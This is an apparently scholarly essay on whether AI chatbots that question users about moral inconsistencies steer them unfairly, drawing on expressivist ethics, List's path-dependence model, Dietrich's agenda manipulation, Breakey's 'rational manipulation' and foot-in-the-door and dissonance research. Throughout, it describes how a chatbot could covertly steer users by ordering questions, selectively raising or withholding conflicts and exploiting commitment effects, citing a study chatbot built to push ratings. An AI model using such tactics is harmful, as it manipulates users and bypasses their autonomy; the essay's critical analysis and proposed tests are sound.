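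Any one of those questions could be a good one. Irreversible consequences do matter, and a user who had overlooked them might be glad of the reminder. The instructions also say that the new rating should be "more justified and more reflective", and in some conversations it may be. But the starting rating determines which way the chatbot pushes. If a user moves from 4 to 6 and comes back the next day to discuss the same event, the same rule would have the chatbot try to bring the rating down. Nothing about the event has changed, so the merits of the case can't explain the change of direction.

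Universalizability can't rule this out. If D, P and S conflict, they do so regardless of who points it out or why, and the person can check the conflict for themselves. To that extent, showing it to them gives them a reason to think again. But a questioner chooses to press the conflict, and we can't tell why from the validity of the inference. One test is whether the questioner would still have raised the conflict if the person had been likely to give up D and keep P. If the questioner would have changed the subject instead, they are using sound reasoning to steer the person.

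Hare could reply that the questioner is making a moral choice too, so universalizability applies to the questioner's conduct as well as to the user's diet, and the questioner should be willing to be questioned in the same way. That is a reasonable moral demand, but a questioner can ignore it without making any mistake about dogs and pigs. A questioner who is happy for everyone to steer everyone else can even accept it. Universalizability therefore makes an inconsistency something people can reason about, but using that inconsistency isn't always reasoning *with* the person. There is also some doubt about whether universalizability is a requirement of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it unlikely that later philosophers will accept Hare's theory as logically valid.

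### How attitudes can be inconsistent

A harder problem for expressivists is explaining what the inconsistency is. People can love the sea and dread it without making a mistake. Stevenson's diners have opposed attitudes because they can't dine together at both restaurants, but a person can refuse dog and eat pork for a lifetime, so D and P are easy to satisfy together. The inconsistency arises when S is added, and S looks more like a claim about how two judgments are connected than a feeling about food.

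Peter Geach identified a related difficulty, now known as the Frege-Geach problem. Someone who says "eating dogs is wrong" may be expressing disapproval, but someone who says "*if* eating dogs is wrong, eating pigs is wrong" isn't expressing disapproval of either. Yet "eating dogs is wrong" has to mean the same thing in both sentences, or a person couldn't combine them to conclude that eating pigs is wrong.

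Simon Blackburn, a British expressivist, offered a solution in *Spreading the Word* (1984). His example is someone who thinks that lying is wrong, and that if lying is wrong, so is getting your little brother to lie. Blackburn suggested that the "if" sentence expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of condemning lying while tolerating getting a little brother to lie. Someone who accepts the "if" sentence but has that combination of attitudes has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility", which he argued can't serve the practical purposes for which people make moral judgments. S would work in much the same way, expressing disapproval of outlooks that treat eating dogs and eating pigs differently. A person who also holds D and P has such an outlook.

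Mark van Roojen objected in *Expressivism and Irrationality* (1996) that a clash of this kind isn't logical inconsistency. A man who disapproves of stealing and also disapproves of disapproving of stealing has attitudes that clash as much as those of Blackburn's liar. But "stealing is wrong" and "it is wrong to disapprove of stealing" don't contradict each other. Both might be true if, say, a tyrant shot a hostage every time somebody disapproved of a theft. So if inconsistency is just a clash between an attitude and a disapproval of having it, expressivists will count some consistent judgments as contradictory.

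A questioner who says "You've contradicted yourself" is criticizing a set of views, and the person can check whether the criticism is correct. Saying "You have an outlook you yourself disapprove of" is closer to criticizing the person. Crispin Wright similarly objected that the failing Blackburn's account describes is moral, not logical. If Wright is right, a questioner who presents that failing as a point of logic claims more authority than the argument has.

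Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) explains where such accounts go wrong. Two attitudes of the same kind can conflict because their contents exclude each other. Planning to be in Paris on Monday conflicts with planning to be elsewhere on Monday, since nobody can carry out both plans, and belief works similarly. But expressivists often need different kinds of attitude towards the same thing to conflict, and they tend to assume this conflict without explaining it.

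P is a good example. There are three ways to put a "not" into "Jon thinks that eating pigs is wrong":

- Jon does not think that eating pigs is wrong.
- Jon thinks that eating pigs is not wrong.
- Jon thinks that not eating pigs is wrong.

"Jon disapproves of eating pigs" has only two places for a "not". Jon may not disapprove of eating pigs, or he may disapprove of not eating them. Neither is equivalent to P, "Jon thinks that eating pigs is not wrong". Expressivists can say that P expresses a further attitude, such as tolerance, but then they have to explain why tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it. People often tolerate things they disapprove of.

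Schroeder's repair uses a single general attitude, which he calls "being for". To think an act wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to think it not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. Applied to the three views, this gives:

- D: being for blaming people who eat dogs.
- P: being for not blaming people who eat pigs.
- S: being for treating the two groups alike when it comes to blame.

A person can do any two of these things but not all three, so the views now conflict in the way incompatible plans do. Schroeder worked the theory out in detail and concluded that expressivism is probably false anyway, because extending it to the rest of language creates too many problems. Even so, the repair shows what an expressivist questioner would have to mean by "these can't all stand", which is that nobody who holds all three views can live up to them, rather than that one of the views must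 be false.

### Gibbard on what discussion is for

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) gives an expressivist account of conversation in which consistency is central. Gibbard holds that someone who makes a moral or other normative judgment is expressing their acceptance of norms. He represents the logic of these judgments using complete systems of norms, which cover every possible act. Each judgment excludes some of these systems. D excludes any system that permits eating dogs, P excludes any that forbids eating pigs, and S excludes any that treats the two differently. Together they exclude every system, so the views are inconsistent. Schroeder's complaint applies here too, because the model represents the conflict between accepting one norm and accepting another but doesn't explain it.

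Gibbard also explains why people care about consistency. In a passage quoted in Morris's *On the Importance of Conversation* (1993), he says that talk is "far more than a carrier of information", because people use it to work out how to live and how to feel about things. Gibbard thinks that the capacity to accept norms evolved because it helped people coordinate. Discussion moves people towards shared norms because they influence one another and hold one another to consistency in the positions they take. It would be impossible to make plans with somebody who could condemn eating dogs in one sentence and have no objection to it in the next. On this account, demands for consistency are part of what normative discussion is, and a person who takes up a position can expect to face them.

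In *Communication for Expressivists*, Alejandro Pérez Carballo and Paolo Santorio draw a related conclusion from the nature of communication. They argue that people who discuss normative matters must presuppose a single standard on which their attitudes ought to converge. The chatbot with the neutral position was given no such standard in its instructions. Its rule was to reverse direction when the user crossed 5, which does not presuppose that any particular rating is right.

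Gibbard distinguishes influence that works through a person's own thinking from influence by authority. If a friend's question makes me think something through and change my mind, I can see the point for myself and no longer need the friend's word for it. If I change my mind because the friend holds the view, I am treating the friend as an authority. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) draws a similar line when it rejects Linda Zagzebski's thesis that people should replace their own reasons with the fact that an authority holds a belief. It proposes a "Socratic" alternative in which authorities give people further reasons to work with.

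Gibbard once changed Morris's mind in this way with a single question. Morris had thought that what is rational for people depends on what they would want if they were fully and vividly informed. Gibbard asked him what food he would want if he were fully and vividly informed about his dinner's passage through his digestive tract. Morris gave up the theory because of his own reaction to the example, so he didn't have to trust Gibbard about anything.

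But the example is disgusting, and it is hard to tell how much the disgust contributed to its effect. The logical point, which a reader can accept without feeling queasy, is that vivid information can put people off things they have no good reason to avoid. Morris adds that David Copp later made him hesitate with another case. You ought to get a leaky radiator checked before driving through a desert, even if you don't know that it leaks, and a theory about what you would want if you were fully informed explains that rather well. Both questions made Morris think for himself, though they pushed him in opposite directions.

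So a questioner can prompt someone's own thought and still steer it, though the person remains able to respond to the next question. Authority is also hard to exclude entirely. Gibbard argued that people can't consistently refuse all authority to others, because the judgments they now trust as their own owe so much to other people's past influence. A user who answers "I suppose not" when a chatbot asks whether dogs and pigs really differ may have briefly looked for a difference and found none. Or the user may assume that a system trained on so much philosophy would have mentioned a difference if there were one. Only in the first case has the user done the thinking, but the transcript would look the same in both.

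### What an AI questioner could say for itself

On Stevenson's view, an AI questioner could say that it used reasons and avoided loaded words, but it would have to admit that it was trying to influence the user. Whether that influence was acceptable is a moral question like any other, as it is for the munition maker. The AI couldn't excuse itself by saying "I only asked questions", since questions are another way to change attitudes.

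Hare's view gives the AI more of a defense. It didn't tell the user to do anything, and if it pointed out a real conflict, that conflict is a matter of logic that the user can check. But the chatbot in the 2026 study could have offered the same defense whenever its comparisons were sound, even though it was trying to move the user to a different number.

Of the three accounts, Gibbard's offers the best defence of pressing an inconsistency, but it also sets the most demanding conditions for the system. The system would have to show that the user worked the matter out and didn't simply defer to the system. To claim the standing of a partner in discussion, it should also be open to influence from the user. A system that states its view on pork and reconsiders when the user makes a good point has a stronger claim to that standing than one that hides its view and calls itself neutral.

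Moral realists, who think that there are moral facts for judgments to get right, can say without changing their theory that at least one of D, P and S is false, and that the questioner is helping the user find out which. But Hare's distinction between telling and getting applies to ordinary facts too. A prosecutor can lead a jury to a true verdict with accurate questions while caring only about winning. The researchers could have given their chatbot the same instructions even if every moral judgment were a statement of fact, and a realist would still have to ask why the chatbot was trying to change the number.

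## How the choice and order of questions can decide the conclusion

A questioner can steer someone using only fair questions, by choosing which to ask first. Take D (eating dogs is wrong), P (eating pigs is permissible) and S (no difference between the animals matters) again. Suppose the person always stands by their earlier answers and changes the next one if it would contradict them.

Suppose a person would normally say that eating dogs is wrong, that eating pigs is fine, and that no difference between dogs and pigs matters morally. These claims can't all be true. If the questioner asks about pigs last, the person has already agreed to the other two claims and concludes that eating pigs is wrong. If the question about dogs comes last, the person concludes that eating dogs is fine. If the question about differences comes last, the person concludes that some difference between dogs and pigs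 must matter.

| Order of questions | View that gives way | What the person concludes |
|---|---|---|
| D, S, P or S, D, P | P | Eating either animal is wrong |
| P, S, D or S, P, D | D | Eating either animal is permissible |
| D, P, S or P, D, S | S | The animals differ in a way that matters |

There are six possible orders, and each of the three conclusions follows from two of them. The person starts with the same opinions every time and makes no invalid inference. A questioner can get the person to drop any one of the views by asking about it last.

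### List's model of path-dependence

Christian List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004) gives the general theory. In the model, a person or group considers several connected propositions one at a time. They have an initial disposition towards each, which is the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. They follow that disposition unless their earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case they accept the implied answer. List calls this rule "priority to the past".

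List's 2002 working-paper version gives an example about compulsory national service. A man is inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that if they should, national service is unjustifiable. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces youth crime, that if it does, it is justifiable, and that it is justifiable. If he starts with freedom, he rejects national service and later denies that reducing youth crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he accepts national service and later denies that young people should be free to plan their own lives.

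List proves that changing the order of questions can reverse a person's verdict on a proposition if and only if some of their dispositions imply the proposition and others imply its negation. So reordering the questions cannot lead a person with consistent views to opposite verdicts. But a Socratic questioner looks for people whose views conflict, and if those people follow the rule, their verdicts depend on the order.

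List thinks the rule makes sense when earlier propositions carry more weight, or when going back on a decision has serious drawbacks, as it does for a court bound by precedent or a government that would lose credibility. Neither condition holds in a conversation about pork. Coming up first doesn't make D better supported than P, and the wide-scope requirement lets the person revise any of the three. One could look for a principled order instead. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich, 2015) studies group decisions in which some issues take priority because of their relevance to others. That helps when one claim is clearly a reason for another, but D and P are both verdicts about particular animals, and neither is the natural starting point.

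List also mentions the opposite rule, under which the person keeps the latest answer and revises an earlier one. Asking about P last would then protect the answer about P from revision. The order still matters, but the questioner needs to know whether the person tends to revise earlier answers or keep them.

The person answering can exploit the order too. A user who sees where the questions are heading may insincerely deny S at the start to keep P. List finds the same incentive in group voting, where members may misreport their views on an early question to get the result they want on a later one.

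### Do people keep their first answers?

A 1947 American survey asked whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to give money to political campaigns. Of the people asked about unions first, 23 per cent said yes for unions and 24 per cent said yes for businesses. Of those asked about businesses first, 14 per cent said yes for businesses and 16 per cent said yes for unions. Both groups treated unions and businesses about equally, but the group asked about unions first was more permissive towards both.

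*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) attributes the pattern to a norm of evenhandedness. By the time the second question reminds people that rivals should have the same rights, they have already answered the first. This closely resembles List's rule, with the demand for consistency as S.

In 1948, 37 per cent of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters, but 73 per cent said so when first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American ones. The effect is usually smaller. When Stark and colleagues repeated the campaign experiment between 2013 and 2015, support for business contributions was only about four to six percentage points higher when that question came second in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain. The reverse effect on support for union contributions was clear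 only in the United States and Canada. List's rule therefore describes a real tendency, but most people in these surveys would probably have given the same answer in either order. However, nobody pointed out a contradiction to them or asked them to resolve it.

Education made no difference to the effects in those surveys, and philosophical training doesn't seem to help either. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size among professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one of the best-known cases, a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person (Switch) or pushes one person into its path (Push). People find diverting the train less acceptable when they judge it immediately after Push, although the case is the same (Mihailov, 2023).

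The order of the cases also influenced whether the philosophers later endorsed some, but not all, of the general principles they were asked about (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). One principle affected was the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. Because that doctrine is one proposed way to distinguish Push from Switch, a questioner who controls the order of cases may influence whether people see a difference between them as well as what they say about each one. In the same study, order effects were no smaller among participants who said they already had a stable opinion.

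Showing people D, P and S side by side might reduce the problem. Stark and colleagues expect the evenhandedness effect only when people first think of the norm at the second question, and someone who sees all three views at once has no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

### What a conversation never reaches

So far, the person has eventually considered every view involved. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the model to people who stop before that. Its main example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With that wording, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When the experimenters told another group that 400 people would die under the certain programme,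 78 per cent chose the gamble.

Gold and List suggest that many people accept two principles that conflict here: that it isn't worth risking that nobody will be saved, and that it is unacceptable to consign people to certain death. Talk of lives saved brings the first to mind, and talk of deaths brings the second. Either principle is enough to settle the choice, so people stop there and don't notice that they also accept the other.

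A Socratic dialogue can stop early in the same way. The questioner asks about D and S, the user says "then I suppose eating pigs is wrong", and the questioner moves on. The user never considers whether S was too hasty, or why eating dogs is wrong in the first place. Gold and List add that a framing effect occurs only if different presentations actually lead people down different routes through their views. The existence of two possible routes isn't enough, and experiments are needed to find out how often people are led down each one.

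A questioner can also replace the question that matters with others. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich 2016), the chair of a central bank's board wants it to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of its three members disagree. The chair takes that question off the agenda and puts two others on it:

| Question | First member | Second member | Third member | Result of a vote |
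|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (taken off) | Yes | No | No | Rejected, 2 to 1 |
| Will the economy grow? (added) | Yes | No | Yes | Accepted, 2 to 1 |
| Would growth push prices up? (added) | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted, 2 to 1 |

The board votes that the economy will grow and that growth implies inflation. These votes commit it to the view that prices will rise, which it would have rejected in a direct vote. Dietrich distinguishes this from changing the order of the questions, because the chair has changed which propositions the board considers. He also proves that, for almost all agendas, the only voting rule that meets a demanding set of conditions for resisting such manipulation is one that lets a single member decide everything.

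That result is about groups, and Dietrich assumes that each member answers the same way whatever else is on the agenda. The chair's trick would not work on a single person with consistent views. But somebody who holds D, P and S is more like the board than like any one of its members. They say yes when asked directly whether eating pigs is permissible, but their answers about dogs and about the differences between dogs and pigs imply no.

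### Choosing which conflicts to raise

A person usually has more than one inconsistency. Suppose a user has these four:

- They condemn eating dogs but eat pork.
- They would ruin an expensive coat to save a drowning child but think they owe nothing to a starving child abroad.
- They say that lying is always wrong but told their grandmother that they loved the jumper.
- They condemn copying music without paying but see no harm in making a friend a mix of favourite songs.

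Each of these conflicts can be resolved in more than one direction. Suppose this user would resolve the first two by becoming stricter, giving up pork and donating to famine relief, and the other two by becoming more relaxed about white lies and copied songs. A questioner could then make the user's moral views stricter by raising only the first two conflicts, or laxer by raising only the last two. In either case, the questioner could truthfully claim to have pointed out real conflicts and let the user decide.

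There are 15 ways to raise at least one of the four conflicts (2⁴ − 1). If each conflict counts equally, five of these selections lean towards strictness, five lean towards laxity, and five are balanced. The questioning is selective if the questioner chooses among them by a rule the user doesn't know. The user can check every conflict they see and still not know that the selection was lopsided, because the evidence is in the conflicts they didn't see.

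Someone with access to more conversations can test whether a questioner's choice of conflicts favors one conclusion by comparing the conflicts it raised with those that were available. A single conversation proves little, because a questioner who picks two of the four conflicts at random will pick both of the stricter ones one time in six. But random picking would produce the same result with ten similar users only about one time in 60 million. Somebody other than the questioner should list the available conflicts. A system that searches only for inconsistencies about meat can raise everything it finds, so comparing its questions with its own list would not reveal the conflicts it left out.

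Another test is to change only the user's starting position. Testers could create two users who hold D, P and S, one inclined to give up P and the other inclined to give up D. They could also compare a user who eats pork with a vegetarian who wears leather. In each case, they would check whether the system questions both users.

Testers need to examine each starting position separately. The chatbot in the 2026 study described earlier had instructions to push low ratings up and high ratings down, so its effects could cancel out in an average over all users. Lopsided selection can also have an innocent explanation, since the stricter conflicts may involve more serious matters, as famine is more serious than a jumper. The tests can reveal a rule of selection, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is good.

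### Breakey on rational manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, asks whether withholding a true and relevant consideration can wrong someone even if everything said to them is true. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks the facts are true but that Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

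1. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of some true information or argument that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because she worries that it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The fourth condition still allows Anna to put her best arguments first, and she hasn't manipulated Bob if she runs out of time before reaching the awkward facts. Hiding those facts in small print doesn't count as mentioning them. In a long discussion or a series of discussions, she will eventually have time to raise them, so she can no longer use lack of time as an excuse.

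Breakey argues that rational manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect Bob's autonomy in three ways. First, it bypasses his consent. He presumably wants to decide using everything he would consider relevant, and Anna's case persuades him partly because she seems to be giving him that. The method fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test" because it stops working if Bob understands what Anna is doing. Second, it disrespects his epistemic autonomy, his standing to weigh evidence for himself. Anna has decided that he would reason badly and has done part of his reasoning for him. Even if his new belief is true, he is unprepared to meet the missing facts later, and Anna has lost the chance to learn from his response to them. Third, it interferes with his personal autonomy, his right to run his own life. Even if Anna reasons better than Bob, she isn't entitled to govern his beliefs and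 the choices that depend on them.

Breakey answers three objections. The first is that people accept plenty of non-rational influence, such as jingles and attractive models in advertisements, so it seems inconsistent to complain about Anna. Breakey replies that people expect those influences and can step back and think, whereas Anna has interfered with the thinking itself. The second is that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked further. Breakey replies that Bob has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, and that a lie doesn't become acceptable because the victim could have checked it. The third is that true beliefs matter, and may lead Bob to act better. Breakey allows that this might justify rational manipulation in a rare emergency, but thinks good consequences don't ordinarily justify violating someone's autonomy.

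A committed consequentialist won't accept that last reply, because it relies on ordinary moral opinion. But they should still worry about Breakey's further point that people overestimate how rational they are and how easily others go wrong. Someone who feels sure that a fact would only mislead Bob is therefore often a poor judge of whether it would.

Many kinds of selective argument escape the charge because the audience has reason to expect the selection. Jurors know that rules keep some evidence from them, customers know that salespeople are trying to sell, and people in an open quarrel know that the other side wants to win. A scientist doesn't have to bring up conspiracy theories. Anna may also leave out facts that she knows Bob already has, and if she writes a book for a general audience, she can't address every reader's concerns. Teachers may choose what to present to young children,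 whose autonomy has less weight, but they should prepare the children to judge those choices later.

Breakey finds other cases harder. A newspaper columnist with a known ideology isn't obliged to take one side, so readers may expect a fair hearing of the other. A doctor may want a patient to accept a treatment but also needs the patient's informed consent. Someone buying a car from their best friend may expect friendly advice but get a sales pitch. Stephen John argues that scientists should sometimes hide how science works, because the public idealises it and would wrongly lose trust in true findings if it learned the reality. Breakey rejects this argument on the grounds that it treats people's beliefs as instruments.

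### Withheld inconsistencies

What Anna leaves out can be an inconsistency. Suppose a questioner sincerely wants a user to conclude that eating pigs is wrong, and has got them to agree to S because pigs are as intelligent as dogs. The questioner also knows that the user considers rats intelligent but poisons them without hesitation. If the user noticed this inconsistency, they might decide that intelligence matters less than they had said and go back on S. If the questioner avoids mentioning rats for that reason, and the user expects an even-handed conversation, all five conditions hold.

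Breakey's exemption for things that Bob already knows doesn't cover this questioner. The user knows what they think about rats and what they said about intelligence, but the questioner is withholding a connection between the two that the user hasn't made.

The definition does not cover every kind of selective questioning. The first condition requires an attempt to persuade, which excludes a system that raises whichever conflicts keep people talking longest. The second requires a thesis that the arguer takes to be justified, and the 2026 chatbot had none, because its target depended on where the user started. Breakey says explicitly that failing one of the conditions doesn't make an argument permissible, and in these cases the questioner can't even offer sincere concern for the truth as a defense.

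The definition also depends on motive, which is often hard to see. Anna might skip the facts because she lacks time or because she fears they would mislead Bob, and her words could be identical in both cases. An AI system's written instructions and its pattern of choices across many users may provide better evidence of motive than anyone has about Anna.

### Which selection rules survive disclosure

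A questioner has to choose which conflicts to raise, because nobody can examine all of their moral views in an evening and raising every conflict at once would be useless. This justifies having a rule of selection, but not hiding it from the user. One can apply Breakey's sunlight test to each rule by imagining that the questioner tells the user about it.

"I picked this at random from the nine conflicts I found" is clearly an acceptable reason to give the user for a question. "You chose the topic" is also acceptable, although people may avoid the convictions that most need examining. So is "I start with the conflicts where most is at stake", but it contains a moral judgment. Someone who cares little about animals will rank eating pork as less serious than telling white lies, so the user needs to know how the questioner measures the stakes.

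A partisan rule for choosing questions can also work when users know about it. A vegetarian charity could say that its chatbot asks about meat because the charity wants people to stop eating it. Users would know to look elsewhere for the other side, as they do with any advocate. But the rule "I raise only the conflicts that I expect you to resolve my way, and I keep quiet about the others" would stop working once users heard it, because they would ask about the other conflicts.

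Disclosure helps only if it is specific. A notice that "questions may reflect design choices" is true of any questioner and gives the user nothing to act on. A more useful disclosure would list the other conflicts the system found, in a line each, and let the user open any of them.

### What an AI system adds

Human questioners have always been able to steer a conclusion through their choice and order of questions, but they forget earlier answers and have to find the conflicts themselves. An AI system with a record of past conversations can compare what a user says about pigs today with a remark they made about fishing last spring. The user may have forgotten the remark or changed their mind since, so a fair questioner would check that they still believe it before calling the two statements contradictory.

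A machine can also search for conflicts with little computation. Two hundred recorded statements contain 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, and D, P and S conflict only as a group of three. Gold and List point out that people can easily miss inconsistencies of this kind, because finding them means working out what their views jointly imply. List's agenda-setter needs enough information about the other person's views, and enough computing power, to work out which conclusion each order of questions leads to. Few human questioners have had either. A system could also withhold the full list of conflicts and choose which ones to raise. With 20 conflicts, it would have more than a million possible selections.

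Scale also matters, because one selection rule in a widely used system pushes every user in the same direction, whereas ten thousand teachers have different biases and some of the effects cancel out. If a rule led just 2 per cent of ten million users to give up a view they would otherwise have kept, it would affect 200,000 people, and none of them could tell from their own conversation. Breakey thinks rational manipulation becomes more worrying when a state authority does it, because of its power and reach. The same reasoning applies to a company whose chatbot talks to millions.

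One advantage of the uniformity is that testers can examine the rule directly. They can send a chatbot a thousand made-up students, each with slightly different opinions, and record what it asks, which they can't do with a human teacher. They can also put D, P and S to it in all six orders.

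## Commitment and cognitive dissonance as sources of pressure

The order of questions matters largely because people tend to stand by what they have already said. Suppose someone has agreed that eating dogs is wrong (D) and that no difference between dogs and pigs matters morally (S). They may then give up the view that eating pigs is permissible (P) because they find D and S more plausible than P, or only because taking back an answer is awkward and contradicting oneself is unpleasant.

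Psychologists study the awkwardness as commitment and the unpleasant feeling as cognitive dissonance. In their encyclopedia entry *Commitment and Consistency*, Isenberg and Brauer call commitment and consistency motivators that "powerfully shape human behaviour". Many of the experiments behind this common claim are small, and the largest did not produce the expected result.

### The foot in the door

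A commitment effect occurs when having said or done something makes a person more likely to act or judge in line with it. The best-known evidence comes from *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), which tested the technique of making a small request before a large one.

The first experiment used 156 women picked from the telephone directory in Palo Alto, California. A caller from a consumers' group asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, all the women got a call asking whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes counting and classifying the products there.

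| What happened in the first call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| The woman was asked to take part and, if willing, answered the questions | 52.8% |
| The woman was asked to take part, but the caller put off the questions | 33.3% |
| The caller only described the group and its survey | 27.8% |
| There was no first call | 22% |

Answering the questions made a large difference. Agreeing to answer them without then doing so added only about five percentage points to the effect of hearing about the group. With so few women in each condition, that is a difference of about two.

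The second experiment involved 112 residents, nearly all of them women. The researchers asked some of them to display a three-inch sign about safe driving or keeping California beautiful, and others to sign a petition on either subject. Two weeks later, someone who didn't know about the earlier request asked each resident to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard. Of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76 per cent agreed, compared with 47 per cent of those who had received one of the other three requests and under 20 per cent of those who had received none.

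These percentages include people who refused the small request, according to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*. About two-thirds of the women in the telephone experiment agreed to the survey, and nobody who refused it later agreed to the visit. So roughly 79 per cent of the women who agreed to the survey and answered the questions also agreed to the visit. But women who agree to surveys are probably more obliging to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the control group with everyone who was asked to take the survey.

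The 47 per cent is hard to explain as a demand for consistency. A person can support a beautiful California and refuse a billboard on the lawn without contradicting themselves. Isenberg and Brauer report that the most popular explanation is self-perception, the idea that people infer what they are like from what they have just done. A resident who has signed a petition may start to think of herself as someone who helps with good causes.

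### How large and how reliable the effect is

Later researchers found smaller effects. James Dillard and colleagues' meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small first request and agreeing to the large one was 0.17. If half of all people agreed to the large request, that correlation would mean about 58 per cent agreed after a small request and 42 per cent agreed without one. The effect also required a prosocial topic.

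*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 foot-in-the-door results involving requests for help, donations and the like. On average, the first request moved people 0.44 standard deviations towards consistency (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another). All 37 results were published, and researchers are less likely to publish weak results, so the true effect is probably smaller.

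They also looked at 176 results from other kinds of study, in which people did, remembered or imagined something good and then had the chance to behave well or badly. In these studies, the first good act did not reliably lead to another. When the later choice involved doing something bad, people who had started with a good act behaved somewhat worse than the control group, an effect known as moral licensing. Writing about their own moral traits made people more generous in one study, less generous in another, and neither in a third.

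Someone who has condemned eating dogs may not feel driven to condemn eating pigs too. They may feel that they have already shown enough concern for animals.

### Why an earlier answer might bind

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the research and identified six psychological processes that a small first request can set off. Each could also operate on a person who has just agreed to D and S:

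| Process | How it might work in the conversation about pigs |
|---|---|
| Self-perception | "I said that about dogs, so I must be someone who cares about animals." |
| Commitment | The person feels bound to the position they took. |
| Consistency | The person wants the next answer to fit the earlier ones. |
| Conformity | The person takes the questions as a hint about what most people think. |
| Attributions | The person asks why they gave the earlier answers, and may put them down to conviction or to politeness. |
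| Reactance | The person notices that someone is pushing them and pushes back. |

Only the consistency process concerns whether the answers fit together, and even it does not help the person decide which answer is false. Reactance makes the person resist the questioner.

In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the large request came immediately after the small one or two days later, and whether the same person made both. The small request raised compliance in every combination except when the same person made the second request immediately. An ordinary Socratic conversation resembles this exception because it has one questioner and no break. Isenberg and Brauer also report that a delay and a new requester generally strengthen the effect, although the 1984 meta-analysis found that delay made no difference.

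The effect can occur without a human requester present. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people to a charity's website. Visitors who saw a petition page before the donation page were more likely to comply with the donation request than those who went straight to the donation page. A chatbot could presumably produce the same effect.

People also differ in how much their earlier answers matter to them. Preference for consistency is a personality trait that describes how much someone wants to be, and to appear, consistent. Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a questionnaire for it in 1995, and found foot-in-the-door and dissonance effects among high scorers but not among low scorers. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) studied a different trait, having a clear idea of who one is. Among students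 with a clear self-concept, those who had first agreed to sign a letter about aid for the homeless were more likely to help with a food drive a few days later. An effect that is small on average can therefore be larger among some users, and a questioner who knows which users they are can exploit it.

### Festinger's theory and the design built on it

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that when one thought implies the opposite of another, the person feels discomfort and looks for a way to reduce it. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues give the example of Paul, who denounces cruelty to animals at dinner while eating a steak. Paul could relieve his discomfort by giving up meat, caring less about animals, or persuading himself that "ethical" meat does them no real harm.

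In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who got one dollar later rated the task as more interesting than those who got twenty. Festinger's explanation was that twenty dollars is a good enough reason to lie, while people paid only one dollar lack that excuse and reduce the conflict by deciding that the task wasn't so dull.

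Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. In the induced-compliance design, people write an essay against their own opinion. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to start. People who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the essay's position. For decades, researchers treated this effect of choice as the characteristic sign of dissonance.

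### The 2024 replication

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was based on a 1983 experiment about a campus alcohol ban. That experiment had ten students in each group and reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, more than five times what is typical in social psychology. For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. Most of the students who wrote against their own opinion argued for higher tuition fees at their university. They had up to five minutes and believed a committee would read their arguments. A control group suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

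| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| Wrote a neutral essay, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 |

The students noticed the reminder, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations). Writing against their own view did have an effect, leaving those who did so freely 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to the policy than those who wrote a neutral essay. That is about half a point on a nine-point scale, and on average they still firmly opposed it.

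Discomfort may not have caused even this small change. Students who argued against their own view did feel more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group. But among those who did so freely, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy. If people change their minds to relieve discomfort, we would expect the opposite. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this result because they hadn't designed the study to test it.

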